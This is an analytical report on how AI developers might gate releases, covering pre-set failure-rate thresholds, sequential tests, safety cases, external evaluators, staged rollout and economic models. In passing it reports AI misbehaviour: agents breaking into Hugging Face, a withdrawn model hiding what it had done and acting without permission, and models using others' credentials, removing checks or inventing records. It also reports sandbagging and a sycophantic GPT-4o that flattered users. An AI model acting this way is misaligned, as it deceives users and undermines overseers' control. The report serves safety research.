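Critics doubt that the assessors will see enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get employee-like access. Under the agreement, Apollo must involve OpenAI before holding substantive conversations with staff OpenAI has not approved. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four groups can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI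 replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had taken the whole assessment to cover only one part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that this was only the initial access and that Meinke had misrepresented it. He said the assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither man publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the restriction is. Nightingale expects Apollo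 will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

If Meinke is right, six people who can see only part of one model's training cannot support a claim about internal deployment, even if they stay for a year instead of four months. With fuller access, they could start well before the trial, since the training records already exist by then and staff are often using the model. Starting early also matters because some failures happen before there is a finished model to try. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

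## Writing the release gate: the evidence that justifies lifting confinement

A developer can gather good evidence during a trial and still end it for a bad reason, such as a launch date it has already announced. To guard against this, the developer can write the release gate before the trial starts. It first names the harms it wants to avoid, sets the highest rate it will tolerate for each level of severity, and calculates how many sessions it needs to show that the true rate is lower. It then puts the conditions in writing, names the people who will decide, and lists the decisions they can make.

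### From harms to sessions

The list of harms should cover more than mistakes in normal use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes people who ask for something harmful from people who ask a harmless question with a risky answer, such as the right dose of a drug. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests for whether AI agents get around restrictions, hide obstacles from the user, expose sensitive data or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. A developer could start with these categories and add harms particular to its own customers.

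Tolerable failure rates are harder to settle. Established safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm, and manufacturers set their risk criteria while planning, before they analyse the product. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus to draw on for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates severity and probability for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but is still in the early stages of working out how. A developer therefore can't look up a tolerable rate, but it can choose the number of failures a day it would be willing to defend in public and divide that by the expected daily use. If it would accept 1,000 misdirected emails a day among 2 billion daily sessions, its limit is 1 in 2 million.

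The rule of three, extended to cover one or two failures, converts this limit into a number of sessions. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 2 million, the developer needs 6 million sessions with no failures, 9.5 million with one or 12.6 million with two. The 10,000 users in the worked example run 200,000 sessions a day, so they would reach these totals on days 30, 48 and 63. If monitoring and participants' reports catch only 80% of failures, each total rises by a quarter. The totals rise further if failures cluster by user.

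*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows from aviation and nuclear power, recommends doing as much of this work as possible before the final training run, when it is least burdensome. The developer should finish it before the trial opens at the latest, because after that it will start to learn which conditions the system will fail and will be tempted to rewrite them. Giving a dated copy of the conditions to someone outside the launch team makes any later change visible.

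That team should not make the decision alone either. A release gate could borrow from the guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 for deciding whether to continue a training run. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a member of another team looks for weaknesses in the safety argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run.

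The people who decide on a release need four options:

- **Widen** access, if every condition holds.
- **Extend** the trial to a new date, if nothing has gone wrong but the evidence is incomplete.
- **Hold** access at its present level while the developer repairs a fault.
- **Withdraw** the system from the participants.

OpenAI chose something close to a hold in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and continued tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it in later releases.

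Withdrawal works only if the developer can do it quickly. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says OpenAI can now stop the output of its research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. A developer could rehearse a rollback in the first week of the trial, while few people depend on the system, and record how long it takes.

### Looking at the results every day

A developer that checks its results repeatedly and releases on the first good day will let through too many bad systems. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 2 million, so the system should not pass. If the developer looks once, on day 30, and releases only if it has seen no failures, it has a 5% chance of releasing the system by mistake.

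Now suppose the developer continues the trial after a failure. It will release the system on day 48 if there has been only one failure, on day 63 if there have been two, or on day 78 if there have been three. Each check alone has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the system, but the chance that the system passes at least one of them is about 11%. If the trial had no end date, the system would eventually pass.

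The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a remedy during the Second World War, when the American military wanted to inspect supplies without testing more of them than necessary. His sequential test compares two possibilities after every observation. Here, the bad system fails once in 2 million sessions and a good one fails once in 20 million. After m million sessions and k failures, the evidence favours the good system by a ratio of

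e^(0.45m) / 10^k

Clean sessions raise the ratio steadily, and each failure divides it by ten, because a failure is ten times as likely from a system at the limit as from a good one. The developer releases the system when the ratio reaches 20. If the system is at the limit, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The developer can therefore check the results every hour, and the chance of wrongly releasing such a system stays at or below 5%.

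Solving for m shows that the developer needs 6.7 million sessions if there are no failures, plus 5.1 million for each failure. With 10,000 users, the trial could end on day 34 with no failures, day 59 with one and day 85 with two. Allowing checks at any time makes a trial with no failures about four days longer than a single check on day 30 would.

The test is hard to pass for systems that are only slightly better than the limit. A system that fails once in 20 million sessions has a 96% chance of passing within ninety days, but one that fails once in 4 million, half the permitted rate, has only a 33% chance. To recognise the second system reliably, the developer would have to compare failure rates of 1 in 2 million and 1 in 4 million instead. That test requires 12 million clean sessions plus 2.8 million for each failure, and the second system would take 195 days on average to pass it. The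 critic who wants a year is therefore partly right, because a long trial is worth more when the developer expects the system to meet the limit narrowly, although recruiting more users would shorten it.

### Whether a repair restarts the clock

Under a strict rule, a repaired system counts as a new system and has to start again from zero. Schäbe and Braband took roughly this view of software components. The rule is easy to apply and hard to abuse, and it does little harm early in a trial. A retrained model that is ready on day 20 can still pass by day 54, but one that isn't ready until day 70 can't pass before day 104. Any retrained model that arrives after day 56 will miss the ninety-day target.

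There is a good case for giving partial credit. If the developer adds a filter that stops an agent from emailing outside the company, the agent's spreadsheet work has probably not changed. A strict rule also gives the developer a reason to put off fixing a fault until after release, when the fix can't lengthen the trial.

Under partial credit, a developer must keep or discard sessions and their failures together. If it removes each failure after fixing the cause but keeps the sessions, its record will always be clean. How much it keeps of both can depend on the size of the change.

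| Change | What still counts | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A filter outside the model that blocks one kind of action | All earlier sessions and failures | Attacks on the filter, and checks that ordinary work still succeeds |
| A new tool or permission | Sessions and failures that did not involve it | Every test that uses the tool or permission |
| A retrained model, or new instructions that accompany every request | Nothing, for serious harms | The whole set of tests, and the full count of sessions |

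After retraining a model, a developer may want to replay old sessions with the new version and count them toward the trial. OpenAI does something similar for agents, using a second language model to imitate the replies that tools would have given. Replays can quickly show whether a repair has made something else worse. However, OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the imitated replies can reveal to the model that it is being tested, so a replayed session should not count as a live one.

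Even under the strict rule, every restart gives the developer another chance to pass by luck. If a developer tries five versions in turn and all of them are at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is as high as 23%. The gate should cap the number of restarts, perhaps at two, and require a hold after that.

### A gate for the trial with 10,000 users

The table applies these rules to the worked example. The limits are illustrative, and another developer could reasonably choose different ones. The threshold for catastrophic harm comes from Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, which reports that OpenAI uses it to define systemic risk.

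| Harm | Highest tolerable rate | Widen access if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: the user can undo it, such as a wrong formula in a spreadsheet | 1 in 1,000 sessions (2 million a day after wide deployment) | Reviewers find at most 20 cases in 30,000 sessions picked at random | Extend, repair and draw a new sample |
| Serious: nobody can undo it, such as a confidential email to the wrong person | 1 in 2 million sessions (1,000 a day) | Users complete 6.7 million sessions, plus 5.1 million for each failure | Extend if the total is short on day 90. Hold after two failures in the first 3.6 million sessions, or three in the first 8.7 million |
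| Catastrophic: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident | One in a century of public use | Reviewers accept a safety case that does not rely on the trial's clean record | Keep the dangerous capability restricted. Withdraw if the safeguards fail and the developer can't contain the harm |

For minor harms, the developer can measure the rate directly. A system at the limit would produce about 30 cases in the sample, but the gate allows only 20 because a system over the limit could produce fewer than 30 by chance. Reviewers read the sessions, so the measurement doesn't depend on users noticing mistakes.

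The hold rule for serious harms is the sequential test run in reverse. The developer stops when the evidence is 20 times as likely with a bad system as with a good one, and a good system has at most a 5% chance of triggering the hold.

A limit of 1,000 a day may be acceptable for misdirected emails but is far too high for deleted company databases. This trial can't demonstrate a low enough rate of database deletions. The developer could instead make the system back up data before deleting it, which turns a serious harm into a minor one, or release the system without permission to delete databases.

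The developer may also want to set conditions that don't depend on failure rates, such as the ninety-day minimum, 300 participants from each reserved group and a rollback rehearsal. These would apply even if it finished the sessions needed to test for serious harms by day 34. It may also want to compare test scores with those of the previous model. OpenAI found that models with better scores on one of its tests generally behaved better in real use, although the scores did not match the rates seen there. Such a test is useful for checking that a new version is no worse than the old one, but not for showing that it fails less than once in 2 million sessions.

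### Harms that no trial can bound

At 2 billion sessions a day, a century of public use is 73 trillion sessions. To show with 95% confidence that a catastrophe happens less than once in that many sessions, the 10,000 users would have to run 219 trillion sessions without one, which would take 3 million years. With a thousand times as many users, it would still take 3,000 years. A trial that could cause the catastrophe would also be unacceptable.

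The developer therefore needs a different argument, and one option is to show that the system is incapable of helping with dangerous tasks. If experts with good tools, plenty of time and a version without filters cannot get it to help with such a task, an ordinary criminal probably can't either. The developer doesn't have to estimate how many people will try. The argument is weaker if the system may be underperforming on purpose, and it can stop holding when somebody builds a better tool for the system to use.

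If the system has the ability, the developer can argue that its safeguards will stop people from using it. Suppose there are 2 billion sessions a day and one in 100 million is a serious attempt at mass harm. That is 20 attempts a day, or 730,000 in a century. If a filter misses 1 in 1,000, 730 get through. If account monitoring misses 1 in 20 of those, about 37 remain. If only 1 in 100 of the people behind them could carry out the plan, the expected number of catastrophes over the century is about 0.4.

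That meets the limit, but only if the layers fail independently. People skilled enough to beat the filter may also know how to avoid the monitoring, and if all of them do, the expected number rises to about 7. The developer should therefore have expert testers try to defeat the layers together, and should assume that real attackers will share any method that works.

OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for failures that are too rare to appear in ordinary use or too harmful to wait for. These agents change a task, see how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost ones. The search can prove that a failure is possible, but finding nothing is good evidence only if the agents are capable enough to have found the failure.

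If the developer can't show convincingly either that the system is unable to cause harm or that safeguards would prevent it, the remaining choice is to keep access restricted. The developer can release most of the system and keep the dangerous part for vetted customers. The trial with those customers then has no planned end, and the developer should say so instead of setting a date it can't justify.

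### Safety cases

Engineers in other industries present arguments of this kind as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) limits such a case to deployment in a given context. The case begins with a claim, for example that the public version of a chatbot will not help an amateur make a nerve agent. The argument might be that the model refuses such requests and that a separate filter catches any answers it does give. The evidence would include the results of expert attacks on both the model and the filter. Someone else then challenges the case, perhaps by pointing out that all the attackers wrote in English.

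A safety case applies only to a given context, so a case for 10,000 vetted users does not cover release to the public. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts release to certain users as deployment, so by that definition the developer needs one case before the trial and another before wide release.

In Britain, the operator of a nuclear site has to write a safety case, and an independent regulator can refuse permission for work that the case does not justify. Aircraft makers also have to satisfy a regulator before their planes carry passengers. They combine tests with analysis of how each part can fail and how that would affect the aircraft, because no programme of test flights could cover a billion hours.

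A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Its recent safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. A developer whose system has run for ninety days without an incident could easily make the same mistake. The dissent report in OpenAI's guidelines is a sensible precaution if its writer has enough time and access to the records.

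Safety cases for AI are immature, and better paperwork will not change that. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student at the University of York, explains that engineers normally argue a system is safe in a specified environment and when used as intended. A general-purpose AI system has no narrow environment, and some users will try to misuse it. Long argues that anyone who applies the usual methods to advanced AI soon runs into unsolved scientific questions about how such systems work.

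An aircraft engineer can estimate how often a valve will stick and trace the consequences, but nobody can do the same for the parameters of a neural network. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an aspiration and says that new, emergent complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. It also accepts that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. For now, a safety case for AI is most useful for showing the assumptions behind a release so that critics can challenge them.

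### What developers' own rules require

In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that developers specify risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one and be ready to pause if those safeguards were not in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that leading developers' policies included conditions for halting deployment. These conditions concern what a model can do and how well the developer has protected it, but seldom how long people have used it.

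OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how the company applies these rules. One report covers whether the model has crossed a threshold, and another covers the safeguards. An internal advisory group reads both, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

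The rule therefore combines a threshold with a judgement and sets no minimum trial period. The thresholds describe capabilities instead of specifying failure rates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing every move. When GPT-6 Astra met that description, OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards, but the framework did not require the company to wait a set number of days.

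The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026, held between its research, internal and external stages, also rest on judgement. Reviewers can consider evidence that no threshold covers. But an outsider who reads that a model has passed cannot tell how close it came to failing.

OpenAI's September guidelines cover training and do not say when to release a model, but a release gate could adapt two of their rules. Under the first, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. Under the second, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run if it discovers something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. In a release gate, an unanswered report of a serious fault would freeze access at its present level, and the discovery of a false assumption would reopen a decision the developer had already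 made.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has come to rely more on judgement. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of developers' policies as they stood in 2025, quotes a commitment to develop "an affirmative case" that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned models "to acceptable levels", which Anthropic did not define numerically. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, centres on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that the new version dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

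That condition weakens the policy as a release gate because it makes the response to a safety problem depend partly on what other companies are doing. Anthropic still paused general releases later that year, but customers and regulators could not have counted on the pause in advance.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed that every developer demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The first threshold would prioritize whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. A common standard would reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting, but someone would still have to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient.

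### Who marks the developer's work

A developer that writes its own release gate can choose easy conditions, classify an awkward failure as minor and appoint the people who decide. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem, explaining that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it scored better on tests that somebody built. ITPro reports that a lawsuit by California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of 80 incidents of lost control and a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. No court has tested those claims yet, but they show why few outsiders will accept a company's word that it met its own conditions.

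Developers reply that independent evaluators already check their work. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside groups that run their own tests, review the company's methods or have experts try the model on real tasks. Any of these can reveal a fault the developer missed. Only the review of methods comes close to assessing whether the gate was fair, and even that may not show whether the company followed it.

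The embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026 go deeper, but their scope is narrow. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR's first assessment covers less than METR had proposed. He also objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers the main purpose of such an evaluator. By contrast, РБК-Україна's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* reports that Anthropic had earlier given METR's researchers the same level of access as employees.

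Transluce's work is the most relevant to a release gate. In its first six-week assessment, the group can see OpenAI's alignment tests and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. A second assessment of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would add information on how test results affect release decisions. If that goes ahead, outsiders could compare what OpenAI's tests found with what the company then did. Transluce will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public may learn little about the decisions made before a model reaches customers.

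Checking a numerical gate requires less access than this. For the trial with 10,000 users, an assessor would need the dated conditions, the number of sessions for each version, the list of failures and the number of restarts. The assessor would also have to read a random sample of sessions, with participants' consent, to see whether the developer had missed failures or recorded serious ones as minor. A developer confident in its gate could also give the assessor one of the vetoes.

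## Weighing delay against early release, and widening access in steps

A developer can make a release gate stricter by requiring more sessions, so it needs a way to decide when more evidence is no longer worth the wait. Delay leaves people without a useful system and may let rivals catch up. A simple model compares the harm from delay with the harm from releasing a critical fault.

### When another month is worth its cost

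Suppose the system has a critical fault with probability p. If it does, testers find the fault at a steady rate r per month, so the chance that they haven't found it after t months is e^(−rt). Releasing the system with the fault would do harm L, and each month of waiting does harm c. If both harms are measured in months of delay, c is 1, and a fault with an L of 100 does as much harm as 100 months without the system.

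A developer that sets the length of the trial in advance then faces an expected cost of

c × t + p × L × e^(−rt)

A longer trial raises the first part of the sum and lowers the second. Waiting longer pays as long as

p × L × r × e^(−rt) > c

Suppose p is 0.2, L is 100 and r is 0.3, which gives testers a 26% chance of finding a fault in the first month if one exists. The left side starts at 6 and falls to 1 after about six months, when the developer should end the trial. If the fault would do a fifth as much harm (L is 20), the developer should end the trial after about 18 days. If L is 100 but r is only 0.05, the left side starts at exactly 1 and then falls, so waiting is never worthwhile.

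The table gives the expected cost of each plan, in months of delay.

| Length of trial | L = 100, r = 0.3 | L = 20, r = 0.3 | L = 100, r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Three months | 11.1 | 4.6 | 20.2 |
| Six months | 9.3 | 6.7 | 20.8 |
| One year | 12.5 | 12.1 | 23.0 |

A three-month trial is better than a year-long one in every column, although six months is better than either in the first. With p at 0.2 and r at 0.3, three months would be the ideal length if L were about 41, and a year would be ideal if L were about 610. The developer and the critic could therefore disagree only about how bad the fault would be, and each could be right about the trial length given their own estimate.

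Whatever the rate of discovery, the best trial lasts at most p × L/(e × c) months, where e is again 2.718. With p at 0.2 and L at 100, that is 7.4 months. For a year to be the best choice, the critic must also show that the expected loss from releasing immediately, p × L, is equivalent to at least 33 months of delay.

When testers find faults very slowly, releasing immediately gives the lowest expected cost in the model, but the expected loss is still 20. Even a year of testing would miss an existing fault 55% of the time, so the developer needs a better test. If expert attackers could raise r from 0.05 to 0.3, the lowest expected cost would drop from 20 to 9.3. If nobody can devise a better test, the developer can reduce L with lasting limits, such as never letting the system delete a database.

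A developer also has to check that the value of releasing the system exceeds the remaining expected loss. Suppose a successor will replace the system in 12 months, so releasing it today is worth 12 and releasing it in six months is worth 6. With r at 0.3, the expected loss after six months is 3.3, so release is worthwhile then. With r at 0.05, releasing today is worth 12 but carries an expected loss of 20, and every later date gives a worse net result. In that case, the developer should keep the system confined or change it.

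The formula slightly understates how long to wait if the developer reviews evidence as it comes in and would release the system as soon as it fixed the fault. After six months in which testers find no fault, the chance that one remains hidden is 4%. The formula gives 3.3% because it also counts trials in which testers have already found the fault. Correcting for this extends the best trial from 6.0 to 6.6 months. Assuming a steady r is a bigger problem, because testers find the easy faults first and then slow down.

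Nobody knows r for a new system, and proposals to slow down AI development as a whole have the same problem. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying any milestone by more than 12 months. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to halve the risk almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all the company's computing power, so the work needs at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both limits. The scenario relies on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes.

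### What economists disagree about

Economists disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to release AI slowly, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn of its harms.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about a new technology's risks as time passes, however few use it. In their model, the technology makes the economy grow faster but may prove disastrous, and some industries that adopt it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster is mildly reassuring, so it is best to start with the industries where the harm would be smallest and admit others as confidence grows.

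Their illustration assumes a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster comes after 20 years on average. It also assumes that half of the industries using the technology can't switch back, and that the damage is one to five times an industry's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster. Adoption should be slower in that case because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, while a short delay gives up little compared with the very large gains to come.

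Under the same assumptions, people learn very little from waiting a year, so this result does not clearly support the critic. Three months without a disaster lower the chance that the technology is disastrous from 20% to 19.8%, and a full year lowers it to 19.2%. If the danger is of this kind, neither trial can provide much evidence about it.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms come to light only through use. There are two periods, and the more people use AI in the first, the likelier they are to discover any harm before the second. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, the possible damage is 4, and people value the second period at 90% of the first. Without any learning, release is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If people learn from use and can withdraw the technology,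 full release is worthwhile up to a 39% chance of harm, because a bad first period prevents a bad second one. (The 39% follows from Gans's payoffs. The threshold printed in the January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign where they give a plus, which would make it 61%.)

If people can't withdraw the technology, Gans's model favours a partial release. At a 20% chance of harm, a planner who expected to learn nothing from use would release it to everyone, but one who expected to learn would start with 69% of people. At a 26% chance, the planner who expected to learn nothing would release it to nobody, while the other would start with 47%. Expecting to learn therefore makes a planner more cautious at the lower risk and more willing to experiment at the higher one.

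*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) considers the setup closest to a trial window, a limited test followed by a decision. The developer it considers is more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society and ignores most of the harm to other people. Making the developer pay for damage doesn't solve the problem, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little. A regulator can do better by capping the number of users in the first period, then using the results to approve wide release or order a withdrawal. When uncertainty is low enough, the regulator should skip the test.

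Their preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed, supports a binding decision after the trial, but it can't settle how long the trial should be because its model measures a test by the number of users and has only two periods of unspecified length. The model also treats irreversible release as a case where the future doesn't count, so testing has no value and the regulator decides on prior beliefs alone. This understates the value of testing a downloadable AI system, since its developer can run a reversible trial on its own servers before publishing the weights.

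Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman partly about facts. If an office assistant misdirects emails, people will discover the fault by using it, so Gans's assumption fits this case well. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove by the time people know that they harm learning. A single AI system can have both kinds of fault.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning through use and through waiting. They ask what a regulator should do if it doesn't know how much the company has learned privately. The rule with the best worst-case result limits how far the company can expand in each period, and the regulator adjusts the limit as evidence arrives. It is also the only such rule that the regulator would still want to keep later, whatever had happened in the meantime. An important assumption is that the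 company also loses if the technology proves harmful, so it slows down voluntarily when it privately learns bad news.

| Work | How people learn of harm | Whether they can reverse adoption | What the model recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time passes | Only in some industries | Start slowly and speed up |
| Gans | People use the technology | Considers both cases | Release faster if reversible, and often partially if not |
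| Guerreiro and colleagues | A limited group tests it | Yes, in the main model | Test, then release or withdraw |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Both time and use | No | Limit each expansion and adjust the limit |

### Widening access in steps

None of these models says how large each step should be, but simple arithmetic helps. The number of failures before a rollback is

failure rate × sessions a day × days to detect the fault and withdraw the system

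Suppose a fault causes one failure in a million sessions and the developer takes four days to notice it and withdraw the system. At 2 billion sessions a day, the fault would cause 8,000 failures. If the developer had first released the system to 1% of the public, the fault would have caused 80.

Even a small step in widening access supplies evidence quickly. One per cent of public use is 20 million sessions a day, more than the trial with 10,000 users supplies in ninety days. At that rate, the 73 million sessions in the critic's year-long trial would take less than four days. The table assumes that failures are independent and that the developer's monitors catch them all.

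| Share of the public | Sessions a day | Failures in four days from a one-in-a-million fault | What a week without failures rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 million | 80 | Rates above 1 in 47 million |
| 10% | 200 million | 800 | Rates above 1 in 467 million |
| 100% | 2 billion | 8,000 | Rates above 1 in 4.7 billion |

If harm grows in proportion to use, a fault with an L of 100 at full release has an L of 1 at the 1% step. Its expected harm is then 0.2, less than the harm from a week of delay, so the developer should move to that step early and spend most of the waiting time there. The step should also reach people whom a vetted trial leaves out, as long as the developer chooses the 1% at random. Choosing the most enthusiastic customers would repeat the trial with more people.

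Widening access in steps, with users chosen at random, can also help detect harms that take months to appear. The people still waiting for access are similar to those who have it, so they provide the comparison group that the four-week study of emotional dependence lacked. The comparison ends once everyone has access, so a developer that moves from 1% of users to everyone in three weeks can't use it to detect harms that appear in the sixth month.

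Widening access in steps gives much less protection when one user can cause a disaster. An attacker who opens 100 accounts has a 63% chance of getting at least one into a release to a random 1% of accounts. Since the attacker may need to succeed only once, L is almost as large at the 1% step as at full release. The developer should therefore test its safeguards against expert attackers before the first public step, or leave the dangerous capability out of that step.

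### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and took about four days to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes the model praising almost any idea uncritically and supporting outright delusions.

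OpenAI began the rollback on 28 April. The next day Sam Altman said that it was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day, as quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

That was fast, but ChatGPT had about 500 million active users. Suppose one in 10,000 of them did something harmful because the chatbot encouraged it. That would be 50,000 people, compared with 500 if OpenAI had started with 1% of users. Those 5 million users would probably have been enough to reveal the problem, since it was so widely noticed. OpenAI could return everyone to the earlier model, but it could not reverse decisions people had already made on the chatbot's advice.

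A longer trial might not have helped, because users' immediate reactions were part of the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to users' thumbs-up ratings. People often like flattery at first, so if OpenAI had judged a year-long trial by the same ratings, the results would probably have been favorable. Reviewers who read whole conversations looking for flattery would have had a better chance of finding the fault.

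This was also an update to a product that people had used for months. Willison (2025) notes that the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. Even a year-long trial before launch could not have tested these updates. A developer should widen access to each major update in steps and keep the previous version ready to restore.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

A developer can't withdraw published weights, and the 1% step limits access only until somebody shares the file. The developer should therefore publish the weights only after a hosted version has passed both the trial and the public steps.

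*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four ways to release a model useful for both attack and defence. The developer can keep it under controlled access, give selected defenders access before releasing it publicly, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with few restrictions. Each option is best under some assumptions. Skilled attackers can remove the safeguards from published weights, but the safeguards may still deter casual misuse.

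A head start helps only if defenders are protected before the public release and before attackers obtain an equivalent model. In the baseline case, Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers need just over a year on average to find an equivalent model. The table applies that assumption to the two proposed trials.

| Average time defenders need | Chance that a three-month window is enough | Chance that a one-year window is enough |
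|---|---|---|
| Three months | 57% | 80% |
| One year | 20% | 44% |

The critic's hospitals, which take most of a year to update their software, are closer to the second row. Extending the window from three months to a year more than doubles their chance of updating in time, a much larger gain than the same nine months bring in the search for faults. Even an endless window could not raise that chance above 51%, because attackers would often find a substitute before the hospitals had updated. These percentages depend on assumed rates, and a developer would have to estimate its own.

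### Who pays for waiting

The loss from waiting, c, falls first on the people who would have used the system, and its apparent size depends on how many years are counted. In one of Gan's cautious policies, the company does only safety research for a year and then resumes development. Customers lose all the service they would have received in the first two years, but only 13% of the service's value over five years. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, 7.5 months of it is enough, and customers lose 4.1% of the value over five years.

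Delay can also favour people who already have good access to AI. At Commey's baseline rates, 21% of sophisticated attackers and 16% of ordinary defenders would have found a substitute after three months of restricted access, rising to 61% and 50% after a year. A long restriction would hold back a larger share of defenders than of skilled attackers. But it would stop most casual attackers, who have few alternatives, and in some cases that is enough to justify it.

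Trial participants also gain an advantage. A bank with early access to a model that finds security flaws can repair its software months before a smaller competitor. The developer can reduce this unfairness by reserving places for small organisations, but only wide release will remove it.

When developers weigh a delay, they worry most about their rivals. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Dario Amodei called this "substantial", according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. He said American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. On those figures, a six-week delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, a three-month delay between a quarter and a half, and a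 one-year delay all of it.

The same report says METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the year before. A six-week delay may therefore hold back as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

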